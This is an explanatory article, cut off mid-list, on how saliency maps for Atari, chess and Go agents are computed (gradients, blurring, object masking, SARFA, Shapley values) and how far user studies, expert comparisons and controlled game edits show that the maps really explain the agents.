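# Testing whether saliency maps explain game-playing agents: user studies and automated measures

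## Game-playing agents, saliency maps and the three tests of an explanation

A saliency map is a picture that marks which parts of a program's input most affected its output. It might shade some of the pieces on a chessboard or colour patches of a video game's screen. Researchers first made these maps for programs that classify photographs. They later applied them to programs that play chess, Go and Atari video games, hoping to explain why a program chose one move over another. To test whether the maps do explain this, researchers have judged them by eye, altered the game to see whether the map changes as it should, given maps to people doing a task, and computed scores that need no new participants. A good result on one of these tests is easy to mistake for a good result on another.

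### Agents, states and values

In this literature, an agent is a program that chooses actions in a game. The state is the situation the agent faces, such as the position on a chessboard or the picture on the screen. Many of these agents learned by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. At each step, the agent receives a state and picks an action, and the game returns a new state and a number called the reward. Training pushes the agent towards actions that bring in the most reward over the whole game.

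Breakout, an Atari game from the 1970s, is a simple example. The player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks at the top. The Farama Foundation's *Breakout* page, which documents the version researchers use, lists four actions: do nothing, fire (which serves the ball), move right and move left. The state is a colour image of 210 by 160 pixels. The player has five lives and earns points for each brick according to its colour.

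Suppose a frame shows the ball dropping towards the left side while the paddle is in the middle. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, often by giving each action a probability. Here it might give "left" 90% and divide the rest among the other three actions. The state value is the total reward the agent expects from this frame on if it follows its policy. The Q-value of an action is the total it expects if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. While the ball is high, one step to the right barely reduces the expected reward, so "left" and "right" have nearly equal Q-values. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, their Q-values differ by the reward the agent would expect to lose by losing a life.

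*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) gives the standard notation of π for the policy, V(s) for the value of state s, and Q(s, a) for the value of taking action a in s. V(s) is the average of the Q-values, with each action weighted by its probability under the policy. The difference Q(s, a) − V(s), called the advantage, measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual play in that state. Designers usually discount later rewards, so the agent maximises r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the rewards to come and γ is slightly below 1. At γ = 0.99, a point that arrives a hundred steps after the first reward counts for about 0.37 of a point.

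In chess the same terms apply to a board. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, discuss a position in which White moves a bishop to the square b6 (written Bb6). From there the bishop attacks Black's queen on c7 and rook on a5 at once, and a white knight on a4 guards b6, so Black cannot take the bishop for free. Now imagine lifting single pieces off the board before White moves:

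- Without the white queen, White is much worse off whatever the move. All the Q-values fall by roughly the same amount, and the state value falls with them.
- Without the white knight, the Q-value of Bb6 falls far more than the Q-values of other moves, because the tactic no longer works.
- Without Black's pawn on c6, Bb6 is worth what it was before, but a different move, Bb4, becomes more attractive.

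Each of these pieces matters in some sense, but Puri and colleagues hold that only the knight belongs in an explanation of Bb6. They designed a method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), to single out such pieces.

### Three kinds of agent

The agents in these studies choose their moves in quite different ways. Atari agents are usually neural networks that read pixels. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) trained agents that take in a shrunken greyscale frame and output both a policy and a state value, a design called A3C. These agents also carry a memory from one frame to the next, since a single frame does not show which way the ball is moving. Another common design, the deep Q-network or DQN, outputs a Q-value for each action and has no separate policy output; the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value.

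For Go, Puri and colleagues used MiniGo, which combines a trained network with a search through possible continuations. Their chess agent, Stockfish 10, scores positions with a hand-built formula and has no trained network. It searches through sequences of moves and replies, skipping those that cannot change its choice.

An Atari network chooses its action using only the pixels on the screen and whatever the agent has in memory. Stockfish chooses its move mostly by scoring positions that could arise later in the game. A saliency map over the 64 squares of the current board therefore summarizes a calculation done largely on other positions, and it is less clear what it would mean for such a map to be accurate.

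### What people want from a saliency map

A saliency map gives each pixel, object or piece a score for how much it affected the agent's output. Researchers often compute these scores by perturbation, changing one part of the input (for instance, blurring a patch of the screen or removing a piece) and recording how much the output changes. Each map covers one decision in one state. Puri and colleagues acknowledge that such local explanations give no direct insight into how the agent behaves in general.

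People want such maps for at least three reasons. The first is debugging. An engineer whose Ms. Pac-Man agent keeps running into ghosts would want to know whether the ghosts influence its choices at all, and Greydanus and colleagues used maps to investigate this. The second is deciding whether to trust an agent, since one that scores well by exploiting a quirk of the game may fail once the quirk is gone. The third is learning from the agent. A strong chess engine's map of a position might show a student which parts of the position matter most.

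These purposes require different things of a map. The engineer needs it to describe the agent accurately, but the student could learn a great deal from a map that misdescribes the engine's calculation, as long as it draws attention to the right tactic.

### Why researchers test the maps on games

Games suit this work because their rules are fixed and an experimenter knows what the ball, the paddle or a ghost does. Game states are also easy to edit. An experimenter can remove a knight from a chessboard without having to invent a background, as they would when removing a dog from a photograph. For Atari games, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, used Toybox, a reimplementation that lets the experimenter set the position of the bricks, ball and paddle directly and compare the saliency maps before and after.

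Chess also has human experts, numerical ratings of their strength, and puzzles with a single correct move. Researchers can therefore ask strong players which pieces matter and mark a solver's answer as right or wrong.

Editing the input has limits even in games. Removing a king makes a chess position illegal, and blurring a frame creates a picture the game would never produce. Atrey and colleagues warn that the network's response to such pictures may not be well defined.

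### Fidelity, plausibility and usefulness

Puri and colleagues conclude that SARFA's maps are "more interpretable for humans than existing approaches". They support this with example maps, a study of people solving puzzles, and a comparison with pieces that experts had marked. The word "interpretable" covers several claims here, and it helps to name them separately.

Fidelity, which many writers call faithfulness, is how well a map reflects what the agent's computation depends on. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of medical imaging, sets a demanding standard, that an explanation should pick out all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others. Some writers use "fidelity" more narrowly, for how closely a simple stand-in model copies the decisions of a complicated one, but here it has the broader sense.

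Plausibility is how well a map matches what people think is important in the position. Usefulness is how much a map improves a person's performance on a stated task. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, drew these distinctions for programs that process language, and complained that many papers conflate faithfulness and plausibility without saying which they mean. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey covering language models, still organises its discussion of how to evaluate explanations around the division between the two.

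A map can do well on any one of these tests and badly on the other two. For example, Greydanus and colleagues deliberately trained a flawed agent. They added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, encoding the move that a strong expert agent would most likely make, and trained the new agent to predict the expert's choice. Such an agent can play well by using the hints. A map with high fidelity to this agent lights up the strip at the top of the screen, which looks wrong to anyone who expects to see the ball and paddle highlighted. It also doesn't help a person learn Breakout, because the ordinary game has no hints. The same map would be very useful to someone trying to find out which of two agents relies on the hints, so a claim that a map is useful has to name the task.

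Someone could also draw a map for that same agent by shading the ball, the paddle and the nearest bricks. The map would look right but be false, and a person choosing between agents would be worse off for having seen it. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the stakes are high. Their example is a judge who relies on a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation.

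A map can also be useful without being a good explanation. In the chess position above, a map that shaded only the bishop and the square b6 would lead anyone solving the puzzle to Bb6 at once. But it would leave out the knight, the rook and the queen, which an expert would want marked, and it would show which move the engine chose but not how the engine chose it.

Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random meaningful words in a text when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the better-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlighted items played no part in the program's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a user's performance should never count as evidence that an explanation is faithful.

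That rule seems right for tasks about the game. It may be too strict for tasks about the agent, such as predicting what it will do in a new state, because a false map should usually mislead people there. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves list one such test among existing ways to measure faithfulness. In it, people try to reproduce a model's decision from the input and the explanation alone. The invented program still shows how a map could help people judge whether the agent's answer is right without being true of the agent.

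### Why quality is hard to measure

Fidelity can't be measured by comparing each map with the correct one, because there is no correct map for a trained agent. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge an explanation of it, they would not need the explanation, and that for similar reasons nobody can supply the right answers in advance. Marks made by chess experts can't serve as the correct map either. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) point out in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that agreement with such marks shows that a map matches human reasoning, which may not be the agent's.

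Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, write that explanations can be "plausible, confident, and wrong with no way to tell". They cite an experiment in which neuroscientists applied their standard methods to a microprocessor whose workings were already known. The methods produced meaningful-looking structure but failed to recover how the chip was organised. Maier and colleagues responded by rebuilding the Atari console in a form that lets researchers trace how each byte of memory influences each pixel. Their version matched the original emulator exactly on 64 games. Researchers can use it to try out explanation methods on a complex system whose mechanism is known, but it doesn't make a network trained to play on the console any less opaque.

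Planting a cue, as with the hint pixels, is a better test because the experimenter has good reason to expect where the map should light up. However, it is conclusive only for agents with planted cues.

Another problem is that a saliency map gives each piece or pixel one number, while the agent's computation may not divide up that way. Fully understanding the agent would not remove this problem. If a second white knight also guarded b6, removing either knight alone would leave the bishop protected, so a method that removes one piece at a time could score both near zero, even though the move needs at least one of them. Puri and colleagues list this neglect of dependencies among SARFA's limitations, along with its inability to mark an empty square as important. Jacovi and Goldberg make a similar, more general point that treating heat maps as faithful means assuming that the parts of the input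 contribute independently. They expect every explanation to lose some information, and they prefer to ask how faithful a method is, and on which inputs, rather than whether it is faithful.

It can even be unclear which quantity a saliency map explains. Huber and colleagues stress that a Q-value combines how good the state is with how good the action is. In the chess example, the white queen matters greatly to the value of the state but hardly at all to the choice of Bb6. A map that shades the queen could therefore be accurate about the state's value, and one that leaves her blank could be accurate about the choice of move.

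Finally, an action in a game usually serves a plan that extends beyond the current frame. Strong Breakout agents often send the ball at one part of the wall repeatedly until it breaks through and bounces along the top, clearing bricks quickly. When the paddle shifts slightly to set up such a shot, most of the reward is many frames away, and Huber and colleagues note that such delayed rewards may not be discernible in the current state. If the agent has memory, part of the cause may also lie in earlier frames, which a saliency map of the current frame cannot show.

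Researchers have tended to supply the agent's plan themselves. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual practice as making maps for a single agent on a few states, then inspecting them by eye and interpreting the agent's strategy. A highlighted gap in the Breakout wall in one frame cannot establish that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels, because that is a claim about behaviour over many frames. Atrey and colleagues treat this claim as a hypothesis, which an experimenter can test by moving the tunnel.

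## How the competing saliency maps are calculated

The main saliency map methods differ in how they change the input and in whether the output they measure is the state value, the whole policy or the Q-value of one action.

### Gradients and other methods that look inside the network

The simplest map uses slopes. A neural network is a chain of operations that calculus can differentiate, so a program can work out how steeply the output rises or falls as each pixel gets brighter. The full table of these slopes is the Jacobian, and the resulting picture is a gradient map or Jacobian map. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, write it out for an agent with Q-values. Close to the current state s₀, they approximate the Q-value of the chosen action by a weighted sum of the pixels:

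Q(s, a) ≈ wᵀs + b, where w = ∂Q(s, a)/∂s at s₀

Each pixel's saliency is its weight in w. A pixel with a large weight needs to change only slightly to shift the Q-value.

A single backward pass through the network gives all the slopes, so the method takes little compute. But a slope describes only the effect of very small changes. Suppose the Q-value depends on the brightness x of one pixel as min(10x, 1), and the pixel's brightness is 0.8. The Q-value is at its maximum of 1, so the slope is zero and the gradient map leaves the pixel blank, even though blacking out the pixel would lower the Q-value from 1 to 0.

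Greydanus and colleagues raise a different objection, that changing a frame in the direction of the gradient usually produces a picture unlike anything in the game, so the gradient may describe changes with no physical meaning. They also found gradient maps of Atari agents generally poor, but they judged this by eye, and a speckled map could be accurate if the network responds to speckles. In their side-by-side comparison on Breakout, a viewer can compare where the maps light up but not how strongly. This is because their code squares the gradients and then multiplies each map by its own "fudge factor" (1 and 15 for the policy and value gradients, 200 and 100 for their own method's maps).

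Later studies also use layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through the network but hands down shares of the output instead of slopes. It starts with the output of interest, such as the chosen action's Q-value, and divides it among the units of the layer below according to what each contributed. If unit i sends unit j a signal zᵢⱼ (its activation times the connecting weight), and unit j has relevance Rⱼ, the basic rule is

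Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

A unit with relevance 6 that received signals of 2 and 1 thus passes down 4 and 2. The program repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. Variants of the rule differ mainly in how they treat negative and very small signals.

An attention map shows weights that the network already computes. A module inside the network gives each part of the screen a weight and scales the information from that part accordingly. *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* describes one such design and reports that adding an attention module to a standard Atari network left its scores about the same. The weights are part of the agent's computation, but later layers may still not use information that received a high weight.

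All these methods need access to a network's internals. Puri and colleagues point out that gradient methods don't work on Stockfish because it isn't fully differentiable. Perturbation, by contrast, needs only the agent's outputs.

### Blurring a patch of the screen

The method of Greydanus and colleagues blurs one small patch of the frame at a time. The program first makes a blurred copy A of the current frame I. It then mixes the two, pixel by pixel, using a mask M that is close to 1 at the chosen point and fades towards 0 further away:

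I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M

The agent sees each frame as 80 by 80 pixels. The blur has a standard deviation of 3 pixels and the mask has one of 5 pixels, so the altered frame is blurred around the chosen point and almost unchanged on the far side of the screen.

Next, the program feeds I′ to the agent in place of I, leaving all earlier frames as they were, and computes two scores for the point:

policy score = ½ ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²

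value score = ½ (V(I) − V(I′))²

Here V is the state value and u is the list of logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities using softmax. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared changes in the logits.

Greydanus and colleagues score every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 runs of the network instead of the 6,400 needed to score every pixel. They then enlarge the result to fit the screen, drawing the policy map in blue and the value map in red.

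They chose blur because covering a patch with a grey square adds new edges and a new colour. Blurring the ball in Pong makes the agent less certain where the ball is without adding a new object. Blurring and blacking out can also lead to different scores on automated tests. They relate the method to the gradient map. The score approximates a squared slope, but only in the direction of a change that means something in the game. They hypothesize that this is why the maps are easier to interpret.

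Blurring an evenly black area leaves it black, so empty space scores about zero even if the agent relies on its being empty. Squaring removes the sign, so the map doesn't show whether a patch raises or lowers the state value. The policy score combines the changes in all the actions, so a patch can score highly because it affects an action the agent was unlikely to take.

Using logits adds a less obvious problem. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves the policy unchanged but still produces a large policy score. Greydanus and colleagues used logits because the maps looked sharper than with probabilities. Puri and colleagues write the formula with probabilities when they restate the method, and this matters for one of their main examples.

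### Masking whole objects

Iyer and colleagues wanted saliency maps that show objects, such as ghosts and pellets, rather than pixels. Their program first finds the objects by template matching. It slides a small picture of each object, called a template, across the screen and looks for close matches, so an object without a template cannot appear on the map. Li, Sycara and Iyer explain in a companion paper, *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), that they made the templates by hand for each game.

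The program then paints over one object in the background colour, as if it had never been there, and asks the agent for the Q-value of the same action again:

w = Q(s, a) − Q(s without the object, a)

Iyer and colleagues keep the sign of w. A positive w marks a "good" object, whose removal makes the action look worse, and a negative w marks a "bad" one. The method runs the network twice for each object, which is quick because a typical screen has few objects.

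A positive w means that the agent expects more reward with the object present. They interpret it as meaning that the object brings the agent future reward, but an agent that had wrongly learned to expect reward from ghosts would also give them a positive w. Knowing what the agent expects is more useful for debugging because it can reveal such mistakes.

This measure is weak because it is calculated from the Q-value of one action in isolation. Suppose Ms. Pac-Man is at a junction with a ghost to the left, and the agent goes right. If the ghost greatly lowers the Q-value of "left" but doesn't affect the Q-value of "right", then w for the ghost is zero on the map that explains "right", even though most people would say the ghost was the reason for the turn. Conversely, an object that raises or lowers the Q-values of all the actions equally gets a large w, although it has no bearing on the choice.

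### SARFA

Puri and colleagues designed SARFA to handle that second case and to fix the policy map's sensitivity to irrelevant actions. Its scores are meant to have two properties. *Specificity* means a feature should score highly only if removing it hurts the chosen action more than the others. *Relevance* means a feature should score low if removing it mainly changes the expected rewards of other actions. In the Bb6 position, specificity is supposed to exclude the white queen, and relevance is supposed to exclude the pawn on c6.

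Write â for the chosen action, s for the original state and s′ for the state after the perturbation. SARFA first turns the Q-values into shares with a softmax and measures how far the chosen action's share drops:

P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

The method captures specificity because Δp is zero when removing a piece lowers every Q-value by the same amount, which leaves the shares unchanged.

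For relevance, SARFA sets the chosen action aside and computes shares among the rest:

P_rem(s, a) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′), summing over all a′ other than â

It then compares these shares before and after the perturbation using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D = Σ P_rem(s′, a) ln [P_rem(s′, a) / P_rem(s, a)], summing over all a other than â

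D is zero if the other actions keep their relative standing and grows as they are reshuffled. To get a number between 0 and 1, with 1 meaning no reshuffling, Puri and colleagues take

K = 1 / (1 + D)

The saliency of the feature is the harmonic mean of K and Δp:

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

The harmonic mean of two positive numbers is never more than twice the smaller one, so a feature needs both a high Δp and a high K to score highly. An ordinary average would not work because it would give a score of 0.5 to a piece that had no effect at all, for which Δp = 0 and K = 1.

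The formulas do not cover some cases. Puri and colleagues compare only moves that are legal both before and after a piece is removed. Removing the bishop makes Bb6 illegal, so the equations give no score to the piece that makes the move. Yet the map does highlight the queen in their example of a queen sacrifice on h7, so their program must use some further rule. The Atari agents from Greydanus and colleagues output a policy and a state value but no Q-values, and Puri and colleagues do not explain what they use instead. The policy's logits would be the natural substitute.

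### A worked example with three pieces

In a position with three legal moves whose Q-values are 2, 1 and 0, the agent chooses the first. Its softmax share is e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) = 7.39 / 11.11, or about 0.665. When the shares are recalculated for only the other two moves, they are 0.73 and 0.27.

Removing a queen lowers all three values by one, to 1, 0 and −1. The chosen move's share is still 0.665, so Δp = 0 and the queen's saliency score is 0.

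Removing a knight lowers the chosen move's value to 0 and leaves the other two moves at 1 and 0. The chosen move's share falls to 0.212, so Δp = 0.453. The other two moves keep their relative standing, so D = 0 and K = 1. The knight's score is 2 × 0.453 / 1.453, or about 0.62.

Removing a pawn leaves the chosen move's value at 2 but raises the second move's value from 1 to 3. The chosen move's share therefore falls to 0.260, so Δp = 0.406. The shares of the other two moves shift to 0.95 and 0.05, which gives D = 0.170 and K = 0.855. The pawn's score is then about 0.55.

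The table compares these scores with those the earlier methods give for the same Q-values. In the formulas of Greydanus and colleagues, the Q-values serve as the logits of the policy, and the state value is the average Q-value under that policy.

| Piece removed | New Q-values | Iyer and colleagues | Greydanus and colleagues, value | Greydanus and colleagues, policy | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
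| Queen | 1, 0, −1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Knight | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.62 |
| Pawn | 2, 3, 0 | 0 | 0.56 | 2 | 0.55 |

SARFA does not mark the queen, as intended, while both older methods do. If the policy score used probabilities instead of logits, it would also be 0 for the queen, with 0.17 for the knight and 0.19 for the pawn. But SARFA scores the pawn nearly as high as the knight, even though the relevance term is supposed to discount such pieces. Iyer's plain difference, which Puri and colleagues criticise for ignoring the other actions, gives the pawn 0.

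This happens because Δp reacts strongly to the pawn and K barely corrects for it. On their web page about the method, *Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution (SARFA)*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that removing the pawn lowers the relative value of Bb6 only because it improves Bb4. They rely on K to correct for this. But Bb4 already held 73% of the share among the alternatives, so however good it becomes, D cannot rise above −ln 0.73, or about 0.31, and K cannot drop below 0.76. As Bb4 improves without limit, Δp approaches 0.665 and the pawn's score climbs to about 0.71, well above the knight's.

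The discount works better if the improved move was unlikely before the removal. If that move started with a 1% share among the alternatives, D could reach 4.6 and K could fall to 0.18, lowering the score to about 0.28 for the same Δp. Chess positions often have thirty or more legal moves, so large values of D are possible. But when removing a piece improves the move that was already second best, SARFA will tend to leave the piece highlighted.

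This isn't obviously a fault. Without the pawn, the agent would have played the second move, since 3 is more than 2. The pawn is therefore part of the reason the agent chose the first move over the second, much as the ghost was the reason for turning right. When Puri and colleagues call the pawn on c6 irrelevant, they mean that it doesn't help explain what makes Bb6 a good move. But Δp measures something closer to why the engine preferred Bb6 to Bb4, and the pawn does help explain that. The harmonic mean is a compromise between these two questions, and the worked example suggests that the balance depends a good deal on the numbers.

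### Scale and sign

Softmax is sensitive to the units of the Q-values. If the Q-values in the example above are in pawns, the usual unit of chess evaluation, they become 200, 100 and 0 in hundredths of a pawn, which engines commonly report. Softmax then gives the best move almost all of the probability. Removing either the knight or the pawn shifts that probability to the second move while K stays at about 1, so both pieces score 1.00. In units of ten pawns, the knight scores 0.09 and the pawn 0.05, which makes the pawn look only a little over half as important as the knight.

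Puri and colleagues give no rule in their paper for scaling Stockfish's evaluations, which makes their chess maps hard to reproduce from the equations. Forced checkmates are a similar problem, because engines usually report them as a number of moves to mate, and anyone reproducing the maps must choose an equivalent value in pawns.

*Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* deals with the units by converting an evaluation of x hundredths of a pawn into White's probability of winning, 1 / (1 + exp(−βx)), where β sets how quickly an advantage turns into a near-certain win. This suits its method, which has no softmax. Feeding such probabilities into SARFA's softmax would cause the opposite problem, because all the Q-values would lie between 0 and 1, and in a position with thirty legal moves no piece could score above about 0.14.

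The paper also has no rule for a negative Δp, which arises whenever removing a piece makes the chosen move more attractive. If removing a black defender changed the Q-values in the example to 4, 1 and 0, Δp would be −0.27 and the formula would return −0.74. With Δp = −0.25 and K = 0.2, it would return +2. Both results fall outside the range of 0 to 1 that Puri and colleagues define for saliency. Anyone who implements the method therefore has to choose how to handle negative values. Setting them to zero leaves such defenders blank, whereas using the absolute value of Δp would highlight them.

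### The limits of perturbation

Puri and colleagues list several limitations of removing parts of the input, and most of them also apply to the blur and masking methods. SARFA cannot mark empty squares, which is a serious gap in chess. A rook may be strong only because the file in front of it is clear, and a mating attack may depend on one square the king cannot escape to. Puri and colleagues suggest adding pieces as well as removing them, but leave this to future work.

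SARFA scores a piece by removing it from the board. A board without a king is illegal, so SARFA gives kings no scores, even when the point of the move is to attack one. The thesis *Explaining a chess agents moves using local interpretable model agnostic explanations* adapts LIME, a general method that fits a simple model to an agent's responses to many altered inputs. The adapted version can move a piece to another square instead of removing it, so it can score the king. On 102 chess puzzles, it performed about as well as the existing techniques.

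Other altered positions are legal but add information. Puri and colleagues hold that a good perturbation should only remove it. Blurring the ball in Pong comes fairly close to this, since it leaves the agent unsure of the ball's exact position. When a pawn is removed from a chessboard, however, the agent sees a position that definitely has no pawn there. The removal may also open a diagonal for a bishop and create tactics that the original position did not contain. The score then reflects both the importance of the pawn and the merits of the new position.

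The warning by Atrey and colleagues about ill-defined responses to altered inputs applies mainly to neural networks. Stockfish calculates from the rules, so it can sensibly evaluate any legal position, however odd.

All of these perturbation maps score one piece, patch or object at a time, which causes the problem of the two knights guarding one square. Shapley values, an idea from game theory, offer a remedy. A piece's Shapley value is the average change in the evaluation when that piece is added to the board, taken over every possible order of placing the pieces one by one. If a move needs at least one of two knights and is worth 1 when it works, the first knight placed adds 1 and the second adds 0, so each knight's average is ½.

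*Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* applies this to every piece except the kings. An endgame with three such pieces requires evaluating only eight boards. A full set has thirty, which makes more than a billion combinations, so in practice a program has to estimate the values from a sample. Many sampled boards will be nearly empty and much further from normal play than a board with one piece missing. The method also explains White's chance of winning, not the choice of a move, so a queen that has nothing to do with the tactic would again receive a large score.

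## Maps read by eye, and the experiments that checked the readings

The formulas that assign a number to each pixel or piece don't determine what a person may conclude from the map. Much of the early evidence for these maps came from researchers who laid the map over the screen, watched the agent play, and described the strategy they thought they saw.

### Strategies in three Atari games

Greydanus and colleagues made saliency videos of three 2,000-frame episodes, using agents that scored well above human baselines at Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. They then watched the videos and noted the strategies and features that stood out.

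Their Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. From watching ordinary play, they had thought the agent was luring the opponent towards the bottom of the screen and then aiming at the top, but the saliency videos changed their minds. While the ball approached, almost nothing was salient except the agent's own paddle. After the agent hit the kill shot, only the ball was salient. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that works because Pong is deterministic, so it hardly needed to watch the ball, and that it had overfitted to one opponent.

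That may be right, but the agent's memory could also explain the result. If the agent had followed the ball closely in earlier frames, blurring the ball in the current one might have little effect. Changing the ball's course mid-rally would help distinguish these explanations, because an agent tracking the ball could adjust, whereas one playing out a fixed sequence could not. In another experiment, Greydanus and colleagues shrank the agent's memory signal by 1% and found that the policy changed most just before the ball reached the paddle. They recognized a similar problem in interpreting this result, warning that the policy might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

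In Space Invaders, the researchers wanted to know whether the agent was spraying shots at dense clusters of aliens or picking out single targets. One alien lit up on the policy map before the agent fired, and then on the value map as the hit approached. They took this as evidence of a sophisticated aiming strategy, but acknowledged that its start is hard to see because an alien the agent had just destroyed also lit up on the value map.

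For Breakout, they expected likely tunnel sites to be salient from early in the game. Instead, a site became salient within a single frame and stayed so until the tunnel was finished. In their example, the wall is barely salient on the value map in one frame, but 20 frames later its far left side is bright, and it stays bright for another 70 frames. They described this as the agent entering a "tunneling mode".

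Each of these accounts is a claim about a plan, based on a measurement of how blurring a region changes the output. Greydanus and colleagues did not edit the game to check any of the three, and their one controlled check, with the planted hint pixels, used different agents. In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps showed that the ghosts were not salient for an agent that kept getting caught. This led the researchers to look at the rewards, where they found that the agent received zero, with no penalty, when a ghost caught it. Anyone can confirm that the penalty is missing, though this doesn't prove that its absence caused the bad play.

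### One position in Go

Puri and colleagues show one Go position, taken from a puzzle website and played by MiniGo. Four white stones threaten three black ones near the top left corner, and Black responds by starting to surround the four. SARFA's map highlights the four white stones and the black stones around them. The method of Greydanus and colleagues highlights almost every stone on the board, and the method of Iyer and colleagues highlights only a few. Puri and colleagues write that SARFA highlights the white group "correctly", but they judge this by their own reading of the position.

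The SARFA paper's abstract lists Go only among the illustrative examples, and the study with human players and the automated score cover only chess. SARFA cannot mark empty squares, which is a bigger handicap in Go than in chess because a player captures a group by filling the empty points next to it.

*Explaining AlphaGo* (Ling, Ma and colleagues, 2019), which appeared before the SARFA paper, evaluated a different kind of map on an open reimplementation of AlphaGo Zero. The maps show how strongly each stone interacts with the newest one in the network's estimate of who is winning. Four-dan players labelled the same relationships, and their labels had a Jaccard similarity of 0.3633 with the maps. If this was calculated in the usual way for two sets of shares (the sum of the smaller shares divided by the sum of the larger), about 53% of the weight overlapped. The players also rated the maps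 3.7 out of 5 on average, between "acceptable" and "good".

Both numbers measure plausibility, but Ling and colleagues give no baseline for either, such as the score of a random map or of one that marks the stones nearest to the new move. They also had an explanation for either sign. They treated a white stone that lowered Black's estimated chances as useful to White, and suggested that a white stone that raised Black's chances was badly placed and had wasted a move. It is therefore difficult to see what result would have counted against the map.

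Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, hoped to teach players new patterns from KataGo, a Go program that has beaten top humans. They scored groups of stones, which avoids the problem with methods that remove one stone at a time. To keep the calculation manageable, they considered only ten stones in each position. They chose 50 groups with guidance from professional players. Some groups fitted the players' understanding, and others confused them. In one position, a group of four stones favoured White by 1.34, but swapping one of the four for a different stone made the group favour Black by 1.71.

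Zhou and colleagues treat such conflicts as possible new insight into the game, but the conflicts could equally be quirks of the network or artefacts of the method. The players who interpreted the groups were also co-authors, and nobody measured whether anyone's Go improved. Neither of these studies evaluated SARFA, so the only evidence for SARFA in Go is still one annotated position.

### Forty-six claims in eleven papers

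To find out how common this way of arguing was, Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers that cited the main saliency methods. In 11 of them, they found a total of 46 claims about agents that used saliency maps as evidence. All 46 treated the salient areas as what the agent was focusing on. Forty (87%) also proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned or why it acted as it did. Only three (7%) came with any further experiment.

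Their appendix lists all 46 claims. Seventeen come from *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents* (2018) by Yang and colleagues, and eight from Greydanus and colleagues. Two groups therefore made more than half the claims, so the 87% is not a reliable estimate for the whole field. The shortage of experiments is more widespread, since nine of the 11 papers have none.

Three experiments supported the readings they tested. Annasamy and Sycara suspected that their Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they added an extra pellet next to a familiar path. The agent went past without eating it. Their Space Invaders agent preferred to shoot from the far left, which worked well against the usual formation, and it kept doing so after they inverted the formation and the tactic stopped working. Rupprecht and colleagues inferred from generated images that their Seaquest agent had not grasped the need to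 surface for oxygen. They then ran the agent and found that it died mostly of suffocation. Researchers are more likely to publish a check that succeeds, so these results are weak evidence of how often readings are right, but they do show that some readings hold up when tested.

One of Atrey and colleagues' two main complaints about the other claims is that they are subjective. No saliency method defines "aiming", so the numbers can't be used to determine whether a bright patch on the wall shows aiming or something else. *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* provides an example among the 46. It claims that one Breakout agent sees shooting through the tunnel as a good strategy, and suggests that a second agent, which also dug tunnels, just strikes wherever it has managed to strike before. Both accounts are reasonable guesses, but the maps don't provide a way to choose between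 them.

They also object that many claims are unfalsifiable, meaning that no conceivable observation would show them to be wrong. One example is the claim that an agent playing Seaquest, where the player is supposed to rescue divers, noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Another is the claim that a racing agent was celebrating before it had won.

"Unfalsifiable" may be a little strong for the claim about the diver. If the agent mistakes divers for enemies, replacing the diver with an enemy should not change how the agent shoots, and an experimenter could check that. The claim becomes testable once someone states what it predicts, and Atrey and colleagues propose a way to make researchers state their predictions.

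### Turning a reading into a prediction

They recommend stating every reading in the form "a concept is salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour". The Breakout claim becomes "the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, which results in it steering the ball there". If that is true, moving the tunnel should move the saliency with it.

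What counts as a fair test depends on how the experimenter edits the game. Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of edit:

- A *distortion* changes the pixels but not the underlying state of the game. The blurring used to make saliency maps mostly falls under this heading.
- A *semantics-preserving* edit changes the state but keeps the concept of interest intact, as when an experimenter mirrors a Breakout screen from left to right.
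- A *fat-hand* edit changes the state and disturbs the concept as well, much as a thick finger presses two keys at once. Their example is teleporting the player to a new position.

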